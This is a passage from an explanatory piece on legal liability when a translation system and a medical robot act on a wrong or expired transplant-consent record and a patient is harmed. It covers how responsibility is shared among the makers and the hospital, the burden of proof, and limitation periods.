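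| What went wrong | Who would probably answer to P |
|---|---|
| The coordinator typed "accepted" after the surgeon had refused | The hospital, if P can prove negligence under national law |
| The database operator's server delayed the withdrawal | The operator under national law, or R's maker if it controlled the feed |
| S turned "provisional yes" into "accepted" | S's maker |
| R injected after the record's "check again by" time | R's maker |

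Several of these can happen on the same night. If S mistranslates the entry and R also ignores its expiry time, P can claim the full amount from either maker, and the makers can settle their shares between themselves. A coordinator's mistake doesn't reduce what R's maker owes P either.

Robot makers can fairly object to being held liable for every false entry, since they can't know what a surgeon decided. But R's maker can still build a robot that refuses expired records and asks before it injects. NHS Blood and Transplant divided responsibility in a similar way when it accepted the blame for errors in the donor register and cleared the DVLA, whose data had arrived intact.

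P would have to prove the defect, his injury and the link between them. This is hard for a patient who can't inspect either program, so a court can order a maker to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker doesn't. The provenance of the entry and R's log of which version it read would then be central to the case. P needs an actual injury. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but it doesn't list a higher risk of reacting to a drug in future.

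Claims normally expire ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the period. The donor register's software ran for about eleven years before anyone traced the fault. Under these rules, a family misinformed in the final year might already have been too late to sue the software's maker.
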